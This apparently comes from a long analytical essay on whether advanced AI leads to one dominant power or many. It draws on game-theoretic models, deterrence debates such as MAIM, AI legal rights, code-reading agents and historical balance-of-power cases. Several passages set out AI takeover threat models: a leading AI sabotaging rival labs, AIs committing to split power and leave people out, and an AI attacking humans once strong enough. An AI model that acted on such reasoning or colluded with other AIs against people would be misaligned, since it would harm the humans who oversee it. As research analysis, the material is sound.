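A coalition needs spare members to be reliable. Three rivals with a combined strength of 3 against a leader with 2.8 have a margin of only 6 per cent. If friction between them wastes a tenth of their effort, they have 2.7 and lose. If one stays out, the leader is 40 per cent stronger than the other two. Even if each rival has a 90 per cent chance of keeping its promise, independently of the others, all three will keep their promises only 73 per cent of the time. Each would prefer the others to do the work of opposing the leader, and the leader can offer any one of them a generous deal to stay neutral.

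It also needs time to act. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two power-seeking AI systems, the second of which starts its development some time after the first. Both take equally long to become able to act. The first then prepares an attack and the second prepares a defence. The attack succeeds if it comes before the defence is ready, which happens when

attack time < lag + defence time

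How fast the systems develop doesn't affect the outcome because it delays both of them equally. If the lag is 180 days and a defence takes 30, any attack that takes less than 210 days to prepare will succeed. A leader six months ahead could defeat three rivals one by one before they were ready, even if together they could outweigh it in a long contest.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein calculate that someone who expects a lag of months, but attacks and defences that take days, should put the chance of a single winner at 92 per cent or more. With average times of 15 for the lag, 30 for the attack and 3 for the defence, the chance is about 0.3 per cent.

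They tentatively expect attackers to have the advantage, judging by computer security. Suppose a system has 100 flaws. If the attacker and the defender each find one at random, there is only a 1 per cent chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found. If the defender fixes 95, an attacker who finds ten still has about a 40 per cent chance of getting in. The defender is safe only after fixing nearly all the flaws, so heavy spending eventually favours defence.

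An attacker also has to consider what happens if it fails. Suppose winning is worth 100 to it, leaving the rival alone is worth 60 and a failed attack is worth nothing. It will attack if it thinks its chance of success is above 60 per cent. If other powers would punish a failed attack severely enough to make failure worth −200, the attacker would need to be about 87 per cent sure of success. A coalition can therefore deter some attacks it could not block, provided enough of it would survive to punish the attacker.

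Slowing everyone down can also help. In another of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the attack takes 100 days, the defence takes 50 and the lag is 51, so the attack succeeds one day before the defence is ready. If scarce resources make the attack and the defence each take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the rival is ready after 126.

The model leaves out a great deal, including bargaining, repeated rounds, and existing armies, police forces and nuclear weapons. It also assumes that an attack permanently disables any rival without a finished defence.

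### Millidge's case for many powers

Beren Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, argues that a single winner is unlikely because a leader would need to double its capability many times before its rivals caught up. Today's models produce at most a few thousand tokens (word fragments) a second, and training a successor commonly takes three to six months, whereas earlier writers often assumed that an AI would think as fast as a computer chip runs and improve itself within hours. A developer six months ahead could train one or two successors in that time. Further growth needs chips and power stations, which also take months or years to build.

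The leader would then have to use its intelligence to gain control. Millidge thinks sabotaging rival laboratories with cyberattacks would be quickest, and that a biological attack might take weeks to months. Winning elections or buying up the world's computing power would probably take too long. Meanwhile, the rivals would have AI systems nearly as good as the leader's to help defend them.

Even without a decisive attack, a small lead could compound. In strategy games such as *Civilization*, more land brings more people and more science, which bring more land, and the largest empire usually overwhelms the computer-controlled ones. But human opponents recognise the danger, unite against the leader and often end up in two evenly matched alliances. Millidge expects several AI systems that appeared at roughly the same time to do the same.

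The comparison with games is weaker than the argument about speed. Players can talk to each other instantly, and most of them want only to win. Millidge points out that real states had neither advantage, and historians would have to judge how well those states balanced one another. Large empires also suffered from rebellion and self-serving officials, whereas an AI made of loyal copies might keep growing without these problems. The argument about speed also has a gap, because an AI could improve the software around it, or learn while it works, much faster than anyone could train a new model. Millidge leans only weakly towards expecting many powers.

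If Millidge is right, some safety measures have a drawback. Better computer security, for example, makes it harder for a hostile AI to take over, but also harder for a well-behaved AI to disable a hostile one. Racing between developers has one benefit in this model, because a second developer close behind the first makes it less likely that either can dominate.

### Striking first

Rivals who fear that a leader will soon dominate them may attack before they know whether it can. Foresight Institute calls this danger first-strike instability. It exists even if AGI is impossible, as long as people with weapons believe that somebody is about to build it.

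Suppose a government values the present situation at 100, domination by a rival at 0, the aftermath of open war at 40 and the aftermath of successful secret sabotage at 90. If it believes the rival will dominate with probability q, waiting is worth 100 × (1 − q). Sabotage looks better than waiting once q passes 10 per cent, and war looks better than waiting once q passes 60 per cent. Because the government acts on its belief, a false alarm can start a war as easily as a real threat.

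In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that domination is much less likely than many people fear. He doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably disarm a nuclear state, because an enormous number of things would have to go right on the first attempt, with no realistic way to test the plan. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, choose targets by coin toss, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities the way traffickers smuggle drugs. Invading a nuclear state would still be extremely dangerous.

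Nuclear weapons thus give some states a protection that doesn't depend on keeping up in AI. They don't protect countries that have none, and they can't stop a rival from growing richer. Fearon worries more that AI will help small groups make biological or chemical weapons. A balance between great powers gives little protection against that, because small groups of fanatics have no cities that a state could threaten in retaliation.

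Another contributor, Karl Mueller, stresses that leaders' beliefs matter more than the facts. Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about what this means for the pace of development. Kreps thinks a long period of uncertainty is the most dangerous, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage expects a fast race to make companies neglect safety and security. Openness would reduce false alarms, but competitors have good reasons to keep secrets.

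### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Any state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project, first by covertly interfering with training runs and, if necessary, by open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. A state that expects this has less to gain from racing.

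In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) most want to deter the use of a large fleet of AI systems to design its own successors without people. They think this would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to respond. They also want governments to discuss their limits in advance, agree on a series of increasingly harsh responses, and eventually inspect one another's data centres.

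AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals' progress is harder to observe than MAIM assumes, so governments might not know when to act. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Mazarr also thinks that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. Nuclear deterrence worked because each side could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on a constant readiness to strike first.

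Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fear, secrecy and miscalculation arise from the race itself, whether or not anyone adopts their plan. They accept that MAIM relies on pre-emption, and compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They deny that a threat needs an exact trigger. The United States has hinted that it might make a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack, and no rival has tried to find out how severe an attack would have to be to provoke one.

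Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the rival. Delaney puts the chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power at 70 per cent. If it did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that America would back down instead of risking a world war. The product is about 25 per cent. These estimates are personal judgements, and raising each by ten points would lift the result to 39 per cent.

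The disagreement affects how data centres should be built and protected, because MAIM works only if they stay vulnerable. Delaney notes that MAIM's supporters might want to build them far from cities and avoid the highest level of computer security. Mazarr instead recommends dispersed, hardened sites and formal promises not to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, deterrence like MAIM would depend on threatening missile attacks.

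In the earlier calculation, hardening removes sabotage, worth 90, and leaves only war, worth 40. A government whose fear is between 10 and 60 per cent would then hold back instead of using sabotage, but one whose fear is above 60 per cent would go to war. Hardening is therefore safer while governments are moderately worried, and more dangerous if they become convinced that a rival is about to dominate them. Promises and inspections help in both cases because they reduce the fear.

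### The risks of one power and of many

A balance among AI systems and their owners may hold without protecting anyone else. Duettmann's essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes the dangers of both a world with one dominant power and one with several.

| One dominant power | Many powers |
|---|---|
| It fixes its own values for everyone, permanently | Tools for biological and cyber attacks spread |
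| Its institutions stop innovating | Somebody may always be attempting a takeover |
| Ruthless people compete for the top position | Parties that follow their own interests end up worse off together |
| One accident or break-in can affect everything | America loses a chance to spread Enlightenment values |
| Fewer people test its AI for deception | |
| Rivals may strike before it takes over | |
| Such governments have tended towards totalitarianism | |

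Duettmann concludes that multipolar worlds deserve more attention, and leaves open which kind of world is better. The left-hand column is longer, but a single item in either column could outweigh all the rest. The danger of a first strike fits neither column neatly, because it arises only when there are several armed powers and one of them makes a believable attempt to dominate.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think many powers would probably be safer for people than one. If each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing human values, a single dominant AI would give people a 10 per cent chance of a good future. In a large population of AIs, about a tenth would be on people's side and could bargain for them. The obvious danger is a long war between AIs in which people are the civilian casualties.

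The example works only if the AIs turn out well or badly independently of one another. With ten independent systems, the chance that at least one shares human values is 65 per cent. If all ten were trained similarly and had the same faults, the chance would stay near 10 per cent. In an interview by Rodriguez, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo imagines one to five companies, each running a million copies of a few of its smartest models, so that about ten minds decide almost everything. Even with millions of agents, there might therefore be far fewer independent chances that one shares human values.

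Competition could also shift power away from AIs that help people, even if they start out strong. Millidge points out that AIs which spend resources on helping people will expand more slowly than those that don't. If the two kinds begin with equal wealth, and the helpful ones' wealth grows by 27 per cent a year and the others' by 30, the helpful ones will hold less than a quarter of the total after 50 years. On the other hand, people in a multipolar world could learn from the first AI's faults and correct them in later ones, whereas a dominant AI has to be right the first time.

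### Law instead of shared values

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about what AIs value. In Overcoming Bias' *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he argues that a law that everyone accepts and that keeps the peace matters most in the long run. Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values* quotes his comparison with choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they mainly need their new neighbours to respect their property. If robots use the same law among themselves as with people, people's savings could buy them a comfortable place in a very rich world.

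The argument depends on the same law applying to people and robots. A robot that wanted to seize people's property would then have to weaken rules that protect its own. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between people who look, talk and act very differently.

However, courts can enforce property rights for one group and deny them to another, as they did in many slave-owning societies. Workers who support pensioners' rights also expect to grow old themselves, whereas AI systems will never become retired humans. Hanson's argument would be stronger if AI systems expected to become obsolete and wanted protection from their successors, because they would then have a reason to defend everyone who was no longer useful.

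AIs may also need law less than people do. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (University of Oxford, 2024), a lecture announcement, starts from the view that people value general rules because they have limited memories, are prone to favouritism and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these weaknesses have less reason to value the rule of law and might prefer to settle each case separately. People could then lose the protection of general rules, which they would still need.

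### Turning conflict into trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein propose giving AIs some legal rights so that they have more to lose from a fight. They start from a game in which people and an AI with different goals each choose whether to attack the other or leave it alone. The payoffs below are illustrative, with people's first and the AI's second.

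| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave the AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the AI does, people do better by attacking it, for instance by switching it off or retraining it. The AI likewise does better by attacking people, whatever they do. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get a payoff of 1, though each would get 3 if neither attacked.

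Salib and Goldstein would let AIs own property, make contracts and go to court. An AI could then work for people and keep what it earned. Without such rights, people could take its work without paying, so the AI would have no reason to trust their promises. Suppose trade adds 3 to each side's payoff as long as neither attacks.

| | AI trades | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People trade | 6, 6 | 0, 5 |
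| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Attacking a willing trading partner now brings 5, while trading brings 6, so peace can last. But it isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack still does best by attacking. With these payoffs, trading is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more likely than not to trade. Small deals that both sides honour could build that confidence.

The gains from trade must be worth more than 2 to each side, or the original dilemma returns. This is a serious problem if people end up with little to sell. If an AI can do an hour of human work for ten cents, it would be barely worse off without human workers. Property rights could also keep the peace while letting AIs gradually buy up land and companies, which would shrink people's influence.

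### Agents that read each other's code

AIs might be able to make promises that people can't. A person who makes a promise may be lying, but a program that reads another program's code can in principle work out what that program will do. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes work by Andrew Critch and colleagues on agents that read each other's code before deciding how to act.

The simplest design cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so it won't cooperate with a program that differs by a single comma. A better one, called FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise attacks. In the first game above, a program that always attacks can't exploit FairBot, because there is no proof that such a program will cooperate.

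Two FairBots can cooperate with each other even though each does so only if it can prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If one can prove that "if this statement is provable, then it is true", then by the theorem the statement is itself provable. Take the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If there were a proof of it, each would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists. Given enough time to search, both FairBots find it, and each gets 3 instead of 1 without a court or a history of trust.

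Real AI systems are far from this. Nobody can yet read a large neural network's parameters and prove how it will behave in a negotiation. Each side would also have to check that the code it had read was the code running, and that the owner couldn't replace it later. Agreements between small programs that control payments or access to computing are more plausible.

### Could AIs leave people out?

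If AIs cooperate better by showing each other their code, this may be bad for people, who have no code to show. Suppose two AIs each have 45 per cent of all power, people have the other 10 per cent, and any two of the three can overrule the third. The Shapley value gives people a third of the influence, the same as each AI, because each party can turn a minority into a majority equally often. An AI that wanted a majority might offer people 20 per cent of what they divide and keep 80 per cent, which is better for it than an equal split with the other AI.

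This is why Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein hope that people could act like small states, which often gain influence by joining coalitions. But if the two AIs can read each other's code, they might commit to an equal split before people make any offer. Each AI then gets 50 and people get nothing. An offer of 80 comes too late, because neither AI can break its commitment. Millidge suggests that AIs in a stalemate might agree to divide the universe according to how much power each holds at the time. People would get very little from this deal if they held very little power when it was made.

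*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, raises a more basic objection. Negotiation works when the parties have comparable power, since each has reason to fear a fight. An AI that could easily defeat everyone else would have little reason to bargain. If the AI in the trading game became strong enough to gain 8 by attacking, whatever people did, trade would still bring it only 6. It would therefore attack, even with full legal rights and a perfect record of honest deals.

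Other AIs could restore the balance if they would defend people, so that an attacker would again suffer losses. At least one of them must gain from people's survival, be strong enough to affect the outcome, and not have already made a deal with the attacker.

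## What history shows about balances of power

In models, a coalition can stop a would-be dominator if its members unite early enough and keep their promises. A well-known theory in political science is that real states usually manage this. In Kenneth Waltz's version, states that see one power growing too strong build up their own forces or ally against it, so no single state stays dominant for long. The theory grew out of the history of modern Europe, where alliances defeated Louis XIV, Napoleon and, twice, Germany.

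### Eight state systems beyond modern Europe

In *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), William Wohlforth and eight co-authors tested the theory elsewhere, using eight case studies that cover more than 2,000 years. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) presents the cases at full length.

| State system | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
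| Near East | 900–600 BC | Assyria came to dominate, then collapsed |
| Greece and Persia | 5th century BC | A Greek alliance kept Persia out of mainland Greece |
| Eastern Mediterranean | around 200 BC | Greek states asked Rome for help, and Rome later ruled them |
| India | 600–232 BC | The Maurya empire took over most of the subcontinent |
| China | to 221 BC | Qin conquered all its rivals |
| Rome and its neighbours | Roman Republic | Rome conquered the Mediterranean |
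| The Americas | 1400–1800 | The Aztec and Inca empires grew until Spain conquered both |
| East Asia | 1300–1900 | China usually led, and most neighbours kept their own governments |

They asked how power was distributed in each system and how the other states responded to the leading one. They counted a system as dominated if one state had political and military control over most of it, so Rome's qualified even though the Parthian Empire and the larger German tribes stayed independent. Making an alliance, rearming or copying the leader's methods counted as balancing only if the aim was to check a potential dominator. Siding with the dominator against a local enemy counted as the opposite of balancing.

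Kaufman and his co-editors write that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance", where hegemony means control of other states' foreign policy. Even when the Greeks succeeded against Persia in 480 BC, only about thirty city-states fought together, while hundreds of others stayed out or took the Persian side.

Wohlforth and his co-authors argued that their choice of cases didn't matter, because a single clear exception refutes a universal law. That is a fair reply to Waltz, but it means we can't use the eight cases to estimate how likely a balance is to last. A better way to estimate this is to code a system at regular intervals, whatever was happening at the time. The political scientist David Wilkinson has done this for several systems, using seven categories that range from many small states with no great power to a single empire.

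*Power Polarity in the Far Eastern World System 1025 BC-AD 1850* (Wilkinson, 1999) classifies the distribution of power in East Asia at 25-year intervals. Of the ten classifications from 1475 to 1700, seven show one leading power, two show a pair of great powers and one shows a universal empire. Yet for most of the five centuries after 771 BC, the region had several great powers. In *The Power Configuration Sequence of the Central World System, 1500–700 BC*, Wilkinson found that the Near East mostly had either several great powers or one leading power. Egypt, Assyria and the Hittites each seemed close to taking over at times, but none built an empire over the whole region in those 800 years.

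Wilkinson (2004), in *The Globalization of the World Systems*, compared four long historical sequences, including the East Asian one. The idea that several great powers are the norm fitted only south-west Asia reasonably well, and the idea that empire is the most stable arrangement fitted only north-east Africa. State systems do not seem to settle naturally into any one arrangement. Nexon (2009), in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, reached a similar conclusion after reviewing four books on the subject, and recommended separating theories of why states balance from theories of why power ends up balanced. States may try hard to balance and fail, or stay roughly equal without trying.

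A balance can also hold through terrible wars, as it did in Europe, where they killed tens of millions of people. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* lists sixteen cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war, though the proportion depends on which rivalries the compilers considered major enough to include.

### Why coalitions failed

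By the third century BC, Qin, in the west of China, was stronger than any of its six main rivals. They allied against it several times, and in 296 BC one alliance forced it to give back land, but none of the alliances lasted. Qin offered alliance members separate deals, bribed ministers and befriended distant states while it attacked nearby ones. Between 230 and 221 BC it conquered all six. The last, Qi, had stood aside while the other five fell, and surrendered almost without a fight.

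These states knew how to stop a dominator. In 284 BC a coalition had crushed Qi, then the strongest state in the east. But Qin belonged to that coalition, and the victory removed the rival best able to resist Qin. Something similar happened in the Mediterranean around 200 BC, when Pergamum and Rhodes, afraid of Macedon, appealed to Rome. Within about a decade Rome defeated Macedon and then the Seleucid Empire, the other great power in the region, which left nobody able to balance Rome.

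Kaufman and colleagues say such failures happen partly because rulers are tempted, as in the models, to leave the fighting to others or accept a separate deal. A distant power also looks less dangerous than a weaker neighbour, and rulers are often unsure which rival is the real threat. Copying the leading power's reforms might help, but powerful people at home often block them because they stand to lose.

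AI systems might overcome some of these problems. Two systems that could verify each other's code might make promises that bribes couldn't break, and a system without courtiers or landowners could reform itself faster than a kingdom. But they would still have to decide which rival to fear. If one developer leads and a second is catching up quickly, an alliance against the first may hand control to the second. AI systems could be even less certain about their rivals than kings were, because an unreleased model is easier to hide than an army.

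### Holding on to conquests

Wohlforth and his co-authors found that one power is likely to dominate if it can govern what it conquers well enough for each conquest to make it stronger, and if no new great power enters from outside.

Burma failed to meet the first condition. In the 1550s and 1560s its king Bayinnaung united the country and conquered Chiang Mai and Siam, and in 1569 a Venetian traveller judged Burma richer and stronger than the Ottoman Empire. But expeditions to Laos stalled, constant conscription impoverished the population, and from 1581 there were rebellions every year. Siam broke away, repelled five invasions and then invaded Burma. Wilkinson recounts that by 1599 Burma had broken up into warring states.

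Qin, by contrast, registered households, sent its own officials to run conquered districts, and drew soldiers and grain from them for the next war. How much of a conquered state's strength the conqueror can use can decide whether the remaining states can still defeat it. Suppose a power of strength 3 faces five states of strength 1, which are stronger together, but it conquers two of them before they unite. If it can use 80 per cent of their strength, it now has 4.6 against the remaining 3. If it instead has to use 0.2 of its own strength to hold down each conquest, it has 2.6 left, and the other three together can still beat it.

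This historical limit would probably constrain AI systems the least, because an AI could run loyal copies of itself in every data centre it captured and exchange messages with them in seconds. But while power stations and chip factories still need human workers, the people who live around those data centres could refuse to keep them running.

As for the second condition, newcomers, above all Russia and the United States, repeatedly rescued the balance of power in Europe. No great power could arrive from outside to rescue a balance that spans the whole world. New AI developers could play a similar part, but they need chips, so a dominant power that controlled the chip supply might be able to keep them out.

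### Madison's opposed offices

Andersen, in *Genealogy of the Balance of Power*, traces the idea of a balance between states to England, where it grew out of a republican tradition of thinking about domestic government. *Gaming the Future* also looks to domestic government, using the United States Constitution as its main example of checks that work. Foresight Institute praises the Constitution for giving each official the least power the job requires and for setting institutions against one another. On this view, slow and quarrelsome government is worth accepting to avoid tyranny.

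James Madison explained the design in *Federalist* No. 51, a 1788 newspaper essay and the source of the book's quotation about men not being angels. Each office needs the means to resist the others and a personal motive for doing so. The president can veto a bill, but two-thirds of both houses of Congress can override it. The president commands the army, but only Congress can fund it, and for no more than two years at a time. Congress can also remove the president. Since officials' ambitions depend on the powers of their office, Madison expected them to defend those powers, whether or not they were virtuous.

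In October 1973 President Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate break-in. The attorney general and his deputy resigned instead. A third official carried out the order, but public outcry forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor, who took him to the Supreme Court. In July 1974 the court unanimously ordered Nixon to hand over secret tape recordings, and he did. Senators from his own party then told him he would lose a vote on his removal, and he resigned.

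The French constitution of 1848 also set two elected powers against each other, a president and an assembly. It limited the president to a single four-year term, and any president who dissolved the assembly would lose office automatically. In December 1851, unable to stand again, President Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte dissolved it anyway. More than 200 deputies met and declared him deposed, and soldiers arrested them. The High Court met to try him, and the police broke up the session. Within three weeks, voters had approved the coup by more than ten to one in a plebiscite held under martial law in much of the country, and a year later he became emperor.

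The French constitution was, if anything, clearer than the American one about what should happen to a president who broke the rules. But weeks before the coup, the assembly had voted down a proposal to confirm its right to call out troops for its own protection, partly because the left distrusted the monarchists who wanted it. Neither the French High Court nor the American Supreme Court had an army. Enough American officials, senators and voters were willing to act on the Supreme Court's decision, but in Paris the soldiers obeyed the president.

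Constitutional checks depend on many people who can each refuse an order. AI systems acting as checks would need the same independence. If copies of one model advised the president, drafted the court's rulings and commanded the police, a single fault or hidden instruction could disable all three at once. Offices meant to check each other would have to use models from different developers, and someone outside those offices would need the power to enforce the result.

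The other precedents that Foresight Institute recommends studying have mixed records. Sparta dominated the Peloponnesian League, and the Dutch United Provinces and the Holy Roman Empire both came to an end during the wars with revolutionary and Napoleonic France. Internal checks don't protect a state from a stronger neighbour, or protect people whom no office represents. By 1860, Americans held almost four million people in slavery, even though the branches of their constitutional government still checked one another.

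### The conquest of Mexico and the survival of Siam

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. They had steel, horses and guns, but alone they could hardly have taken Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital and one of the largest cities in the world. Tlaxcala, a neighbouring state that the Aztecs had failed to conquer, first fought the Spaniards and then joined them. Tens of thousands of soldiers from Tlaxcala and other states took part in the siege of 1521. By then smallpox, which the invaders had brought, had killed much of the city's population and one of its emperors.

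Tlaxcala saw its alliance with the Spanish as ordinary balancing against a dangerous neighbour. In return, the Spanish crown let it keep a good deal of self-government. But Spain became its overlord, and Tlaxcala could not resist Spain as it had resisted its neighbour. People who enlist a powerful AI against their human rivals could make the same mistake.

Siam, now Thailand, was also much weaker than the Europeans who wanted to control it, but it never became a colony. In 1687 it broke an English blockade, and a year later it defeated a French plan to take over the country. The danger was greater in the nineteenth century, when Britain conquered Burma on one side and France took Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos on the other. Siam gave up a lot. A treaty of 1855 limited its import duties to 3 per cent and exempted British subjects from its courts. In 1893, after French gunboats forced their way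 to Bangkok, it surrendered its Lao lands east of the Mekong. Three years later Britain and France agreed to leave its central river basin alone.

Siam survived largely because Britain and France each preferred a neutral country between their empires to a shared border. Its kings also built a central administration, which made it harder for outsiders to recruit the provinces against the capital, as Cortés had done in Mexico. Nor did a new disease kill much of its population.

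Rivalry between stronger powers doesn't always help the weak. In the same decades, European governments settled many of their disputes in Africa by agreeing on who would take which territory. Siam was lucky that its neighbours valued a buffer. Two rival AI powers might also leave people in control of something as a buffer, but they could find it simpler to divide everything between themselves.

### Rights and the need for people

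The worry about gradual disempowerment relies on another reading of history, in which states gave ordinary people rights because they needed their labour, taxes or military service. Some good evidence supports this reading. In 1297 Edward I of England, short of money for a war in France, had to promise not to raise such war taxes again without the consent of the realm. In 1918, after four years of total war, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, most women over 30, and men as young as 19 who had served. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds to fight in Vietnam.

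However, a ruler who needs people can also force them to work. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, which made the survivors' labour more valuable. In England, landlords tried to hold wages down by law, but workers left for better offers and serfdom gradually disappeared. Labour was also scarce in much of eastern Europe, but landlords and rulers there tied peasants more tightly to the land over the following centuries. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that serfdom and slavery are profitable where land is plentiful and labour is scarce. American planters needed the people they enslaved and gave them no rights. Being needed seems to have helped people mainly where they could leave, refuse or organise.

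A wartime need for women's work was neither always necessary nor always sufficient for them to gain the vote. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, without a major war. British and French women both worked in munitions factories during the First World War, but French women did not gain the vote until 1944. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have argued that nineteenth-century elites widened the franchise mainly to avoid revolution. This rival explanation also depends on ordinary people having power that automation might take away.

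A better test is what happened to rights after a need had passed. Britain ended conscription in 1960 and the United States in 1973, and neither took the vote away from those it no longer drafted. People who have rights can use them to defend those rights. Some of the material gains may have been less secure. The political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies for the world wars increased taxes on the rich far more than countries that did not, and top rates fell in the decades after mass armies became less important. Other causes, such as the growing ease of moving money abroad, probably contributed to that fall. The test is only partial, because these governments still needed their citizens' work and taxes.

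### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Historians know most about states that survived long enough to leave records. Ancient texts credit the Zhou, who came to dominate northern China in the eleventh century BC, with destroying 99 states and subjugating 652 more. Most were probably villages or small groups of them, and almost nothing is known about whether they tried to unite. Wilkinson's sources for the Near East include the inscriptions of boastful conquerors, and where records are missing he often had to guess whether a state was quiet or had collapsed. The same bias affects smaller comparisons, where a state such as Siam is easy to study because it survived.

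Past domination was also reversible. Assyria fell within a few decades of its greatest extent, and every later empire in these cases eventually lost its dominance. If a balance has a 20 per cent chance each century of giving way to a single dominator, and a dominator has a 20 per cent chance of falling, the system will be in balance about half of the time over a very long period. If a dominator can never fall, the chance that the system is still in balance is only 33 per cent after five centuries and 11 per cent after ten. An AI singleton might never fall, so a historical record that seems tolerable for ancient kingdoms would be much more worrying if it applied to AI.

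The rivals in all these cases were people of similar ability. Qin's neighbours could understand its reforms even when they failed to copy them, and Siam's officials could learn European law. People may not be able to learn what a far more capable AI knows, though another AI might. Human powers also grew slowly, because it takes nearly two decades to raise a soldier or an official, and an enemy could count them during that time. A developer with enough chips can double its AI workforce in an afternoon. That could upset a balance before the other side noticed, but it could restore one just as quickly if the weaker side also had spare chips.

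## Simulations and tests of many AI systems acting together

Having many AI systems doesn't by itself create a balance of power. If they all overlook the same flaw in a plan, none of them can warn people about it, and if they can't keep agreements, they can't unite against a would-be dominator. Researchers can already study both problems by comparing the mistakes different systems make and having AI agents play games with one another.

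### The case for a mixed team

The best-known mathematical argument for diversity is by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they found that a team picked at random from a varied pool of problem-solvers did better than a team of the best individuals.

One simulation has 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with its own value, and the task is to find the highest value. Each problem-solver is a list of three different numbers from 1 to 20. The problem-solver (4, 12, 13) checks the points 4, 12 and 13 steps ahead, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three is higher. In a team, each member starts where the last one stopped. There are 6,840 possible problem-solvers, and a team of ten picked at random did better than a team of the ten that did best alone.

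The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, repeated the simulation and printed an example of each team, which helps explain the result. Three of the ten best lists contain the same numbers (6, 10 and 17) in different orders. The best team uses ten different step lengths, while the random team uses 19. A team gets stuck at any point that is higher than all the points it can check from there. If the values are random, a point is higher than ten others with probability 1/11 and higher than 19 others with probability 1/20. The best team can therefore get stuck at about 180 of the 2,000 points, and the random team at about 100.

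Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which assumes that every problem-solver sometimes gets stuck, that some problem-solver can improve on any answer except the best one, and that extra copies of a problem-solver add nothing. Thompson objects that the conclusion almost restates these assumptions. Her example has six problem-solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly produce at least one copy of each, and all six together always find the best answer. But the best fifty results from 10,000 throws will be fifty copies of the same problem-solver, which sometimes gets stuck.

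She also attributes the simulation's result to randomness rather than diversity, because teams chosen for maximum diversity did worse than typical random teams. But the measure of diversity compared lists position by position, so it counted (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different even though they check the same distances. A team could therefore score highly on this measure and still get stuck often.

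*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls Thompson's criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but accepts the point about randomness. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) argues that ability matters much more than diversity under realistic assumptions. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, random teams tend to be more varied than expert teams when there are many possible methods and the problem is "rugged", with many places to get stuck. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* is the most cautious, concluding that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that we can't reliably use these models to determine when.

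One of Thompson's objections is that an employer can't hire fifty people from six applicants. This has less force for AI than for people, because an AI company can run fifty copies of one model. Copies of a language model can give different answers, so a second copy may help a little, but a weaker model that gets stuck in different places may help more. We can't determine from the theorem whether today's models differ in this way.

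### Five votes and how much they are worth

Suppose five AI systems each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the majority decides. As in the earlier example with three judges, voting improves accuracy only to the extent that the systems make mistakes on different questions.

| Where the errors fall | Majority right | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 94% | 0.03% |
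| Half on questions that fool all five | 89% | 10% |
| All on the same questions | 80% | 20% |

In the middle row, a tenth of the questions are ones that every system gets wrong, so adding systems with the same blind spots could not raise the majority's accuracy above 90 per cent. The last column matters most for safety, because when all five systems agree on a wrong answer, nobody has a reason to check it.

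Real panels seem closer to the bottom of the table than the top. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences were related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The panel agreed with the majority view on 72.0 per cent of items, and the best single model on 71.8 per cent. If the models' errors had been independent, the panel would have scored about 94 per cent.

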